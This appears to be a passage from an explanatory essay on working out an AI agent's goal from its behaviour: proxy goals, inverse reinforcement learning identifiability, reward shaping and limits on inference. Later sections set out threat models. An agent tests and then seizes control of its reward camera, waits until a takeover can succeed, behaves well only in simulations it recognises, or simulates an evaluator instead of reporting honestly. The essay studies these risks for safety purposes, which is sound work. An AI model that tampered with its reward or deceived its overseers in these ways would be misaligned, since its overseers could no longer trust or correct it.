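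3. Set the share of each kind of level. The loss from pursuing the proxy, a·C, must exceed the shortfall ε that training tolerates. If C is 1 and ε is 0.01, each proxy needs more than 1% of the levels. Since ε is usually unknown, 10% is a reasonable starting point, and one can then check whether a larger share changes the agent's behaviour. Keep some ordinary levels too, because agents that trained only on the distinguishing levels of keys and chests did badly on the ordinary ones. If distinguishing levels are hard to produce in quantity, use regret-based selection, preferably with an exact measure of regret.
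4. Test on separations that were not part of training. If the training levels moved the coin, the test might also remove the wall or put the coin to the left of the starting point. Record how often the agent reaches the proxy as well as the intended goal, to tell misgeneralization from incompetence, and compare the results with those of an agent that cannot see the goal. Report each kind of level separately, since some of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' agents did well on most cheese positions but failed on a few.

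The final test should use the exact agent that will be deployed. If one training run in 500 produces an agent with an unusual goal, a test of ten other agents has only about a 2% chance of including such an agent. If the agent fails a test, developers can add levels of that kind to the training, but the next test then needs a new way to separate the intended feature from those that usually occur with it.

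## Inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour in several environments

An observer who cannot retrain an agent may still be able to work out its goal by watching what it does. The usual method is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which looks for a reward function that explains the agent's behaviour. In a single environment, many reward functions explain the behaviour equally well. Observing the agent in a second environment can rule out all but one of them, up to an added constant, but only if that environment differs from the first in the right way.

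### Two rooms and two buttons

Suppose an agent spends each minute in room A or room B and presses one of two buttons. In either room, the A button gives it a 20% chance of being in room B the next minute, and the B button gives it an 80% chance. The agent presses the B button 95% of the time. Perhaps it wants to be in room B and gets a reward of 1 for each minute there. Or perhaps it likes pressing the B button, gets a reward of 0.3 for each press, and doesn't care which room it ends up in.

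Both explanations predict exactly 95% if the agent is noisily optimal, which means that it usually chooses the better action but errs more often when the actions are close in value. Let r(s, a) be the reward for action a in state s, T(s′|s, a) the probability of moving to state s′, and γ the discount factor, which sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. V(s) is the value of being in state s, including future rewards and a bonus for varying one's actions. The agent chooses action a with probability

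π(a|s) = exp{ [r(s, a) + γ·Σ T(s′|s, a)·V(s′) − V(s)] / λ }

where λ sets the amount of noise. Let γ be 0.5 and λ be 0.1. If the agent wants room B, being there is worth 1 more than being in room A, and the B button raises the chance of getting there by 60 percentage points. Pressing it is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.3 more than pressing the A button. If the agent likes the B button, pressing it is also worth 0.3 more. Either way, the odds are e³ to 1, or about 20 to 1.

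Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show how general this problem is. Solving the formula for the reward gives

r(s, a) = λ·log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ·Σ T(s′|s, a)·V(s′)

They prove that whatever numbers replace V, the resulting reward function will produce exactly the observed behaviour. With n states and k actions, the reward function consists of n·k numbers. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the behaviour supplies only n·(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves one free number per state.

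The agent's behaviour in the example leaves two numbers in its reward undetermined. One is a constant added to every reward, which never affects behaviour. The other is how the reward is divided between being in room B and pressing the B button, so a reward of 0.5 per minute in the room plus 0.15 per press fits the behaviour just as well. Watching the agent for longer in the same environment would not determine either number.

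### The rank condition

If the observer also watches the agent in a second environment, and its reward function is the same there, the formula must give the same reward in both:

λ·log π¹(a|s) + V¹(s) − γ₁·Σ T¹(s′|s, a)·V¹(s′) = λ·log π²(a|s) + V²(s) − γ₂·Σ T²(s′|s, a)·V²(s′)

There is one such equation for each state and action, and the unknowns are the n values of V¹ and the n values of V². The equations can never fix all 2n unknowns, because a constant can always be added to the reward. At best they fix all but one, which happens when the coefficient matrix has rank 2n − 1. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) prove in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the matrix has this rank. Cao and colleagues had given an equivalent condition that was harder to check. With three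 environments, the required rank is 3n − 1.

The agent with the buttons could next be placed in either of two environments. In one, a wind blows toward room B and raises both chances of ending up there by 20 percentage points. In the other, the buttons are unreliable. The table shows how often the agent would press the B button under each explanation.

| Environment | Chance of room B after the A button and the B button | Wants room B | Likes the B button |
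|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% and 80% | 95% | 95% |
| Wind | 40% and 100% | 95% | 95% |
| Unreliable buttons | 40% and 60% | 73% | 95% |

The wind changes where the agent ends up but not the difference between the buttons, so the agent behaves as before under either explanation. The rank condition gives the same verdict. Here are the coefficients of V(A) and V(B) for each environment:

| Room and button | Original | Wind | Unreliable buttons |
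|---|---|---|---|
| Room A, A button | 0.6, −0.1 | 0.7, −0.2 | 0.7, −0.2 |
| Room A, B button | 0.9, −0.4 | 1.0, −0.5 | 0.8, −0.3 |
| Room B, A button | −0.4, 0.9 | −0.3, 0.8 | −0.3, 0.8 |
| Room B, B button | −0.1, 0.6 | 0, 0.5 | −0.2, 0.7 |

Both wind columns are linear combinations of the original columns. The first, for example, is 1.2 times the first original column plus 0.2 times the second. Combining the original and windy environments therefore gives a matrix of rank 2, one short of the 3 required. Combining the original environment with the one with unreliable buttons gives rank 3.

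A different discount factor can also be enough to tell the two goals apart. With γ = 0.9 in the original rooms, the agent would press the B button 99.5% of the time if it wanted room B, but still 95% of the time if it liked the button. When only the discount factor differs, Rolland and colleagues' condition requires the differences between the actions' transition matrices, stacked together, to have rank n − 1.

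### Environments that are nearly the same

The rank condition assumes that the observer knows the agent's action probabilities exactly. Suppose the second environment changes the chances from 20% and 80% to 21% and 79%. The rank is 3, so the reward is identifiable in principle, but the agent would press the B button 94.8% of the time under one explanation and 95.3% under the other. The observer would need to see more than 8,000 presses for this gap to reach two standard errors, compared with about 16 for the unreliable buttons.

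Cao and colleagues therefore recommend checking the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the equations constrain each combination of unknowns. The smallest is always zero because of the free constant, so the second smallest is the one to check. It is about 0.20 with the unreliable buttons and about 0.01 with the nearly identical environment.

The observer may also have to estimate the transition probabilities. Rolland and colleagues show that if the error in each estimated transition matrix is at most ε, the rank condition holds for the true probabilities whenever the matrix built from the estimates has a second-smallest singular value greater than ε·√(2k) times the larger discount factor. In the example, this threshold equals ε.

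### Predicting behaviour without identifying the reward

In Rolland and colleagues' tests with 18 states and five actions, random pairs of environments met the rank condition in all 100 trials. But no number of environments is enough if the state includes an exogenous variable, which changes independently of the agent's actions and the rest of the state. For instance, an agent might get a reward for sunny weather, but since it cannot affect the weather, its behaviour would never reveal this.

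An observer who only wants to predict the agent's behaviour may not need to settle such questions. Rolland and colleagues prove that watching the agent in two environments is enough to predict its behaviour in a third if and only if watching it in the third as well would not narrow down the reward any further. Watching the agent with and without the wind is enough to predict its behaviour in any other wind that shifts both chances equally, but not what it will do with unreliable buttons.

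They tested this in a grid world with 400 states, where a randomly changing wind was the exogenous variable. After four environments with different wind patterns, more environments gave no new information about the reward, and the inferred reward led to the right behaviour under new wind patterns.

Knowing the form of the reward can also help. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, the matrix had rank 552, below the 799 required. But when Rolland and colleagues assumed the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, existing capital and new investment), they could recover the weights exactly.

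### Choosing the environments

An observer who can design the environments can learn much more about an agent's reward. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) consider an agent that always acts optimally and whose reward depends only on the state. They distinguish two kinds of ambiguity about that reward. The first kind arises because adding a constant to all rewards, or multiplying them by a positive number, doesn't change the agent's behaviour in any environment, so no experiment can detect it. (A noisy agent does reveal the scale of its rewards relative to its noise, because it errs less when more is at stake.) The observer can resolve the second kind by trying the right environment.

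If the observer can set the transition probabilities freely, their procedure removes the second kind in two stages:

1. Pair up the states and let the agent choose between staying in its state and moving to the other one in the pair. Each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state. Find the worst state in the same way.
2. In each remaining state, let the agent choose between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and the best state otherwise. If it gambles, raise α in the next experiment. If it stays, lower α. The value at which it is indifferent shows where the state's reward lies between the worst and the best.

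A single environment can test all the states at once, so the number of experiments grows only with log(d/ε) for d states and an accuracy of ε. With 100 states and an accuracy of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 20 environments are enough.

Few observers have this much control. Someone studying a mouse can move the walls of a maze but can't make the mouse jump to another corner. For such cases, Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule that picks the available environment that is sure to rule out the largest volume of reward functions, whatever the agent does. If the best possible strategy needs n experiments, the greedy rule needs at most n times a logarithmic factor to do almost as well. In one of their mazes, an agent always walks to square x, often passing through square y. Adding walls that make x further away than y can reveal whether the agent also values y.

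Other kinds of evidence are also more informative in some environments than in others. *CRED* (2026) infers a reward from people's choices between pairs of paths, and searches for environments in which those choices would be most informative.

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) infer a reward from a noisily optimal expert's demonstrations in a fixed list of environments. The expert first demonstrates in each environment in turn. The method then repeatedly selects the environment where a demonstration is expected to add the most information about the reward. They measure how much reward an agent would lose by optimizing the inferred reward instead of the true one. After the first phase, the upper bound on this loss shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on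 the length of the list. An environment outside the list can bring an additional loss, which more demonstrations cannot reduce, if its best behaviour depends on part of the reward that no listed environment reveals.

How much the choice of environment matters depends on which environments are available. When ten environments all revealed the same information, choosing among them made no difference. Villin and colleagues tested a set in which some environments were redundant and others unusual. After 100 demonstrations, the worst loss over 1,000 new environments was 0.126 for a version that chose actively from the start, 0.196 for taking the environments in turn, and 0.244 for using only one. With 100 random mazes, active choice needed 20 demonstrations to match the result of taking the mazes in turn for 100.

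The active rule often picked mazes in which walls cut off every goal. The expert then wandered at random, which showed that none of the squares it could reach was worth more than the others. Unsolvable levels were useless for training the agents that Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied, but they can be informative to someone watching a trained agent.

### How many tests a list of candidates needs

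Often the observer has a short list of candidate goals. If each test has r distinguishable outcomes, m tests can separate at most rᵐ candidates, because only rᵐ different sequences of outcomes exist and candidates that predict the same sequence can't be told apart. This limit holds even if the observer chooses each test based on earlier results. Separating eight candidates with two-outcome tests therefore takes at least three tests.

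Suppose an agent is looking for one of eight objects, and an observer wants to know which. If the observer puts four objects at each end of a corridor and watches which way the agent goes, that halves the list, so three well-chosen arrangements identify the object. If the observer instead puts one object at one end and the rest at the other, it may take seven tests. In a room with eight corners and one object in each, a single test could be enough.

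Noise increases the number of tests needed. If the agent goes the wrong way 10% of the time, three tests give the right answer with probability 0.9³, or 73%. Running each test five times and taking the majority raises this to 97%, but takes 15 runs. A better design could use fewer, but information theory implies that near certainty requires at least about six runs on average, because each run supplies at most 0.53 bits of information and separating eight equally likely candidates takes 3 bits.

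Repetition works only if the errors are independent. If the agent can't see red objects, it will make the same mistake every time.

### What robust behaviour reveals about beliefs

IRL assumes that the agent knows how its environment works. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) instead assume that the observer knows the agent's goal, and ask what the agent's behaviour reveals about its knowledge. They prove that an agent that adapts well to a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment.

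A simplified example shows how the proof works. An agent forecasts whether a river will flood and gets a reward of 1 if it is right. It believes the chance of a flood is q, which we do not know. We tell it that with probability p someone will open a dam and cause a flood, and that otherwise nothing will change. The chance of a flood is then p + (1 − p)·q, and the agent should switch its forecast to "flood" when this exceeds one half. If it switches at p = 0.375, q must be 0.2. Repeating the test with the rainfall fixed at different levels shows how the agent thinks floods depend on rain. *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the general argument as working backwards from the outcome to its causes, then to their causes, and so on.

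If the agent's forecasts are always the best possible, its beliefs must be correct. If its forecasts can fall short of the best by up to 0.02 on average, q is known only to within about 0.016. Richens and Everitt prove that in general the error grows in proportion to the shortfall for small shortfalls, though weak causal links may go undetected.

The theorem has four main assumptions:

- The agent's decision does not affect anything that its reward depends on, apart from the direct effect of the decision itself. Forecasting a flood meets this condition, but building a dam does not.
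- The best decision depends on the state of the environment.
- The observer knows the agent's reward function.
- The agent does well under every intervention that changes a variable without reference to the others, and under every random mixture of such interventions.

Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extend the result to agents whose actions change their environment. Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025), in *General agents need world models*, prove that an agent that can achieve a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that one can extract this model from the agent's behaviour. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends that result to agents that choose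 at random or see only part of their environment, although random choices make the extracted model less accurate.

These theorems require robustness, which limits how far they apply to an agent with an unknown goal. The CoinRun agents failed when someone moved a single coin, so the first theorem does not show that they had learned what causes reward. It does imply that an agent that relies only on correlations can't be robust to every such shift.

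The inference also depends on knowing the reward function. If a missed flood is 1.5 times as bad for the agent as a false alarm, it should switch at a 40% chance of a flood. Switching at p = 0.375 then means that q is 0.04. In this example, another test can separate the goal from the belief. We tell the agent that a flood is certain with probability p and impossible otherwise, so its beliefs about the river no longer matter. The value of p at which it switches then shows how it weighs the two mistakes. This works only if the agent believes what we tell it and makes no systematic errors, since irrational behaviour can look like a different goal.

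### What behaviour in one environment leaves open

Most observers can't test an agent under every shift. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate what an observer can still predict. They assume that the agent maximizes a known reward according to its own causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effect of each decision in the environment where the agent was observed. They ask whether these assumptions rule out any decision in a new environment.

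In their main example, an AI system chooses between treatments 0 and 1. In the data, 40% of patients have high blood pressure. Treatment 1 works for all of these patients and treatment 0 for half of them. Doctors now plan to use the system for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at the high level. The data do not show how the other 60% would respond at that level:

- If treatment 0 would work for all of them and treatment 1 for none, the success rates are 80% and 40%, so treatment 0 is better by 0.4.
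- If the reverse is true, the rates are 20% and 100%, so treatment 1 is better by 0.8.

The system's model could match either possibility, or anything in between, and still fit the data for every patient. The system's past behaviour therefore doesn't show which treatment it will choose. If more than two thirds of the patients had had high blood pressure, and the treatments had worked equally well for them, treatment 1 would have been better even in the worst case.

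Bellot and colleagues prove several general results of this kind. Observing an agent that is also competent in other environments narrows the range. But if the agent knows that some mechanism has changed but not how, its earlier behaviour rules out nothing. Telling it how common each kind of patient is in the new environment can make its behaviour somewhat predictable again.

They also consider an agent that pursues a proxy goal. Suppose that when a treatment works, the system's own measure of success agrees at least 90% of the time. Under their bounds, treatment 0 could then be better by up to 0.64, or treatment 1 by up to 0.82. Without an assumption about how the proxy relates to the intended goal, each bound widens to 1, the largest possible difference, and the observed behaviour gives no information about what the system will do.

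## Candidate goals that no feasible intervention can separate

An observer who chooses environments well can still be left with several candidate goals that fit everything the agent has done. How much this matters depends on why the tests didn't separate them. If the same behaviour best serves all of these goals in every possible environment, nobody needs to know which one the agent has. If the goals differ only in environments that are too dangerous or expensive to create, the uncertainty may last until the agent encounters one. If the agent might be pursuing its goal badly, its behaviour can fit almost any goal, however many environments the observer tries.

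### Rewards that are equivalent everywhere

Rescaling all rewards by a positive number never changes which behaviour is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved the same for a much larger family of changes. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential. Whenever the agent moves from s to s′, add to its reward

γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Starting from state s₀, the discounted extra rewards add up to

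[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ·[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²·[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does every later term. After T steps, only the two ends of the sum remain:

γᵀ·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to nothing as T grows. What remains, −Φ(s₀), depends only on where the agent started, so it is the same for every policy and the best policy stays the best. The transition probabilities do not appear in the calculation, so the result holds under any dynamics. (If episodes end, the final states need a potential of 0, or the agent may come to prefer one ending to another.)

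Designers use such additions, called shaping rewards, to speed up learning. Ng and colleagues also proved that any addition outside this family can change the best policy in some environment. One agent learning to ride a bicycle got a bonus for progress toward a goal, and learned to ride in a loop to collect the bonus over and over. If the bonus had been based on a potential, the agent would have lost as much by moving away from the goal as it gained by moving toward it.

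This is consistent with the rank condition, under which two environments can identify a reward up to a constant, because that condition assumes that rewards depend only on the current state and action. A shaped reward can also depend on the next state. Suppose the agent with two rooms and two buttons gets a reward of 1 for each minute in room B, with γ = 0.5, and room B has a potential of 1 and room A a potential of 0. The shaped reward is then 0.5 for each move that ends in room B, which leads to the same behaviour as the original reward whatever the buttons do. With the original buttons, the shaped reward averages 0.4 for pressing the B button and 0.1 for pressing the A button, the same as a liking of 0.3 for the B button plus a constant. With the unreliable buttons, the averages are 0.3 and 0.2, which no longer match that liking. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends Ng and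 colleagues' result by describing all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies in a given task.

Watching the agent learn may not reveal the shaping either. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one without them that starts with estimates of future reward based on the potentials.

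The equivalence does depend on the discount factor. If the shaping uses γ but the agent discounts by δ, the terms no longer cancel, and the agent in effect receives an extra reward of

(γ − δ)·Φ(s)

for every state s it visits after the first. With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.99, each visit to a state with a potential of 10 costs the agent 0.9, so it has a reason to avoid the very states that the designer marked as promising. This ambiguity is therefore harmless for behaviour unless someone changes the agent's discount factor or gives the inferred reward to an agent with a different one.

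### Goals tied together by history, law or definition

A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, which in its pond are usually flies. Philosophers disagree about whether the signal in the frog's brain that triggers the snap represents a fly, food or a small dark moving thing. An experimenter can easily separate these candidates by sending a BB pellet past the frog, but the result doesn't settle the dispute. The frog may well snap at the pellet. As with the bacteria that swam toward a chemical they could not metabolize, that could be a success, if the signal represents a small dark moving thing, or a mistake, if it represents a fly or food.

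The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* surveys theories in which what a signal represents depends on its function, usually what past selection favoured it for. These theories allow for mistakes, because something can fail to perform its function. But selection favoured frogs that caught flies by snapping at small dark moving things, and the two occurred together in their ancestors' ponds. If the coin is at the wall in every CoinRun level, researchers can move it and run the levels again, but nobody can rerun the frogs' evolution with flies and small dark moving things separated. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* describes the same problem for neurons whose activity might represent prey, a flying insect, a small target or a black dot.

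PhilPapers' *Teleological Accounts of Mental Content* calls this the main objection to such theories and says their defenders answer it in different ways. Some look at how the frog uses the signal and conclude that it represents food, because swallowing the thing helps only if it is food. Others look at what produces the signal and conclude that it represents a small dark moving thing, because the frog's eyes respond to size, darkness and motion, not to nutrients. Bergman (2024) accepts that the content is indeterminate and asks how much indeterminacy a theory can tolerate. *Seeing Past Causes* argues that when a theory assigns several contents to one signal, each content helps to explain something different.

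That last reply seems the most useful for studying agents. Knowing the trigger lets us predict the frog's next snap, but we need to know about the food to explain why frogs have the reflex. Developers already know what they trained an agent for, but they need to know what triggers its behavior to foresee failures.

Definitions can tie variables together more tightly than history does. In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines imagine that total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. Nobody can change the total without changing at least one of the parts. In their example, a medium total means that one part is high and the other low. The chance of heart disease is 80% if LDL is high and 10% if HDL is. Among untreated people with a medium total, it is 61%. A drug that brings patients to a medium total could therefore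 do great harm or great good, depending on which part it leaves high. A randomized trial of one drug would give a single figure and would not show that another drug might give a very different one.

Trials of several drugs could reveal the problem. If the drugs change HDL and LDL in different proportions, the relation between total cholesterol and heart disease changes from trial to trial, as the gauge's relation to the river did. In a second example, both ways of reaching a medium total give a 30% chance of heart disease. Only the total then matters for heart disease, but the HDL level still matters for another illness that only HDL causes.

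The same reasoning applies to goals. Suppose an agent that plans patients' diets is trying to reduce either total cholesterol or LDL alone. An experimenter cannot lower the total while holding all its components fixed, but can offer the agent a diet that replaces some HDL with the same amount of LDL. An agent that cares only about the total would be indifferent, while one that cares only about LDL would refuse. A definition can therefore rule out some tests but may still allow one that separates the goals. Where a law or definition rules out every such test, the difference between the goals is harmless. For example, an agent that prefers light of longer wavelengths in a vacuum also prefers light of lower frequencies, and will never have to choose between them.

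### A reward and what it measures

Some goals are easy to tell apart in principle but dangerous to test. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an agent cannot distinguish the message that carries its reward from what the message is about. *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article in The Conversation, explains this with a magic box that displays a number from 0 to 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward.

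All the agent's rewards so far fit two hypotheses, that its reward equals the number on the box or that it equals the number the camera records. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward will match the paper, which refutes the box hypothesis. No experiment can refute the camera hypothesis, because every reward reaches the agent through the camera. After this test, the best plan for getting reward is to control what the camera records and stop anyone from interfering.

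Developers could try to correct the agent by pressing a button whenever a reward should not count, which Cohen discusses in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. The agent's data would then fit a slightly longer hypothesis equally well, namely that reward equals the number the camera sees unless someone has pressed the button.

To learn which number the agent pursues, the developers would have to give it a real chance to seize the camera. Cohen points out that people would shut down an agent that made a clumsy attempt, so an agent that plans far ahead would wait until it could succeed. Nobody should run a test in which it could succeed. A simulated opportunity is safer, but an agent that recognizes the simulation can behave well there and differently elsewhere. Similarly, the representation that Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed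 ignores the spurious features only near the training data.

The argument has six assumptions. The first four lead the agent to the camera hypothesis:

- The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people do.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
- It has no strong initial bias toward the box hypothesis.
- Experiments cost it little.

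The other two conditions make the result dangerous. The agent's available actions must be rich enough to make taking control possible, and an advanced agent must be able to beat people in a contest where winning is possible.

Cohen expects the third assumption to fail for a chess program, because "I get reward for winning at chess" is much simpler than a hypothesis about a computer on Earth that evaluates a simulated game. But an agent that works in the wider world already has to model computers and cameras, so the camera hypothesis adds little complexity.

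Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* disputes that trained agents will seek reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it would reliably choose getting reward with its task unfinished over finishing the task with no reward. Training with a reward for eating pizza may produce an agent that wants pizza rather than reward. The CoinRun agents also ended up with a goal other than reward. A later note limits the essay's claim to policy-gradient methods that do not use a model of the environment.

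Cohen replies that an agent facing a series of unfamiliar video games has to learn what counts as success in each. It must therefore treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about its goal, and it can tamper with that observation. *When is reward ever the optimization target* calls for proofs or experiments showing which algorithms produce reward optimizers, and mentions that the writer gwern believes many do.

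Turner's objection weakens the prediction that agents will tamper, but the ambiguity remains. An agent that wants pizza and an agent that wants reward will both eat the pizza as long as that is the only way to get the reward.

### The truth and what an evaluator believes

A similar ambiguity arises when people train a model to answer questions. Suppose the model labels code as correct or faulty, and a human engineer checks the labels. The model might learn to report whether the code is correct or to predict the engineer's verdict. Both earn full reward whenever the engineer is right, but they differ on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find.

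*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves that perfect feedback cannot guarantee an honest model. An answer is honest if it is the one the model itself considers most probable. An evaluation simulator is a model that gives the answer the evaluator would consider most probable. The theorem has three conditions:

- The reward depends on whether the answer matches the evaluator's best guess.
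- The evaluator is right under every training distribution but wrong under some other distribution.
- The training method might produce any agent that behaves optimally under all the training distributions.

Under these conditions, training may produce an evaluation simulator, an agent that always gives the evaluator's answer. This follows from comparing a reward of 1 for true answers with a reward of 1 for answers that match the evaluator's. In training, the same answers earn both rewards, so an evaluation simulator is optimal there, and the training method might produce it. Outside training, it repeats the evaluator's mistakes.

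The evaluator's mistakes during training can make this problem worse. Suppose the engineer always overlooks one kind of fault, which appears in 1% of the training examples. A model that reports these faults loses reward on those examples, while a model that has learned the engineer's habits does not. A second theorem shows that if the evaluator's mistakes are learnable, every fully capable agent is an evaluation simulator. Random mistakes do less harm because the model can't predict them.

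The first theorem shows that an evaluation simulator is possible, not that it is likely. It covers questions about the value of a single variable and assumes that the developers and the model describe the world with the same variables. Relaxing that assumption would probably make the problem harder, because it's unclear what an honest answer would be if the model had no concept matching the question.

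One way around the theorem is to let the evaluator observe more. For example, developers could run code for a year, then correct the engineer's labels using any faults that appear. This penalizes a model that predicts the engineer's first verdict, but not one that predicts the result of a year's testing, which will still miss some faults.

Another way is to use a training method that favours honest agents on grounds other than their answers. The theorem covers only feedback on behaviour, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* suggests feedback based on a model's internal workings as a subject for future research. Economists' methods for eliciting private information do not solve the problem, because a model has to remain honest later, when no reward depends on its answer. An auction can make it worthwhile for bidders to reveal what an object is worth to them, but only because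 the winner receives it.

### Good pursuit of one goal and bad pursuit of another

A chess player who wins almost every game may want to win and play well, or may want to lose and be so bad at it that every move is the worst one for losing. Testing the player against new opponents or in new openings can't distinguish these explanations, because both predict the same moves.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, generalize this. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and limitations. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, since a planner can ignore the reward. The ambiguities that Amin and Singh described are either harmless or removable with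 more environments, but this ambiguity is neither.

An assistant helping such a person has no safe choice. Suppose scores can run from 0 to 100 and the assistant's plan achieves 60. The plan falls 40 short of the best result if the person wants a high score, and 60 short if they want a low one. For any plan, the two shortfalls add up to 100, so at least one of them is 50 or more. In general, every plan has at least half the largest possible regret under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

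Preferring the simplest explanation does not help. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, and they construct three very short explanations of any behaviour:

- The planner ignores rewards, and every action has a reward of 0.
- The planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and whatever the person does has a reward of 1.
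- The planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, and whatever the person does has a reward of −1.

Each of these explanations is barely longer than a description of the behaviour itself. A realistic explanation separates the person's wishes from their biases, which takes more information. Reversing both its planner and its reward function gives the opposite explanation and adds only two minus signs. The argument is not fully formal, because program length depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it still holds for reasonable languages.

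Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding normative assumptions about the planner or the reward function, which observation alone cannot supply. People often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must share some of these assumptions. One might be that a player who curses after a move probably regards it as a mistake. Another approach treats biases as sensible shortcuts for a mind with limited time in our ancestors' environment. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this is extremely hard in practice and confuses people's goals with those of evolution.

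The problem is less serious if the only aim is to predict behaviour. A player who wants to win and a player who wants to lose but is bad at losing will make the same moves, so an opponent need not know which one they face. The difference matters when someone pairs the goal with a different planner. This happens when an assistant adopts a person's goal and pursues it competently, and it may also happen when developers make an agent better at planning. Developers can sometimes inspect the planner directly. If a chess program searches for the move with the highest score, there is little doubt about how its score relates to its moves. But a network that learned to plan during training has no parts labelled as the planner and the goal.

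### What to do with the candidates that remain

One option is to keep every candidate that fits the evidence and act only where they agree. Cohen has designed an idealized agent along these lines. It keeps a set of plausible models that are consistent with its past, judges each plan by the model that predicts the lowest reward, and asks a human mentor to act when every plan looks bad. Suppose it considers the box and camera hypotheses equally likely:

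| Plan | If the box counts | If the camera counts | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do useful work | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Show the camera a paper that reads 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.3 |

An agent that maximized the average would hold up the paper, while the cautious agent would do the work. This approach assumes that the intended goal is on the list and that the candidates agree about something useful. It fails with Armstrong and Mindermann's full list, where any plan that scores 0.6 out of 1 under one goal scores 0.4 under the opposite goal. The cautious agent also learns slowly about anything its mentor never tries. Cohen expects it to match its mentor eventually and perhaps do better, but would still prefer that developers stick to imitating people.

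The alternative, choosing one candidate and optimizing it, is riskier. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* concludes that a proxy reward must meet demanding standards before it is safe to optimize. It suggests treating rewards inferred from behaviour as training aids rather than specifications, but notes that its strict definitions weaken this conclusion.

Using a simplicity prior to identify the intended goal assumes that this goal has the shortest description. If each extra bit of description halves a hypothesis's probability, a hypothesis that needs 30 more bits is about a billion times less likely. A gap that large could keep a chess program from concluding that it should tamper with its computer. The prior helps much less when the rival goal is only slightly more complex, and it favours the wrong goal when the rival is simpler. Cohen suggests that developers might deliberately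 make the process that delivers reward more complicated to describe, but treats this as an open question.

Inspecting an agent's internal representations can separate goals that its behaviour does not. Trinh and colleagues found no sign that their CoinRun agent represented the coin, and an agent cannot steer toward something it does not represent. Finding a representation proves less, because the agent may not use it. A capable evaluation simulator, for example, could represent both the truth and the evaluator's opinion. In principle, researchers could alter its representation of the opinion but not of the truth, and see whether the answer changes. The test would act as a distinguishing environment inside the model, which researchers could create without danger. The test assumes that they can identify both representations and change one without disturbing the other, which is the kind of modularity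 that Cartwright doubted.

The remaining option is to use the agent only in conditions like the tests. If an agent passes all of 3,000 independent tests, we can be 95% confident that it fails less than 0.1% of the time in such conditions. This assumes that the conditions of use come from the same distribution as the tests, and that the agent can't tell the two apart.

Developers can also limit what an agent has reason to plan for. An agent that cares only about the next hour's reward has little use for a plan to take over the world. But if it could break the clock that ends the hour, developers would need to know how long that would take. Cohen also proposes sealing the agent in a room with its operator and ending its task before the door opens. If the room is sealed, the agent would have nothing to gain from events outside, but its work would be useful only insofar as the operator could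 understand it and take it out of the room.
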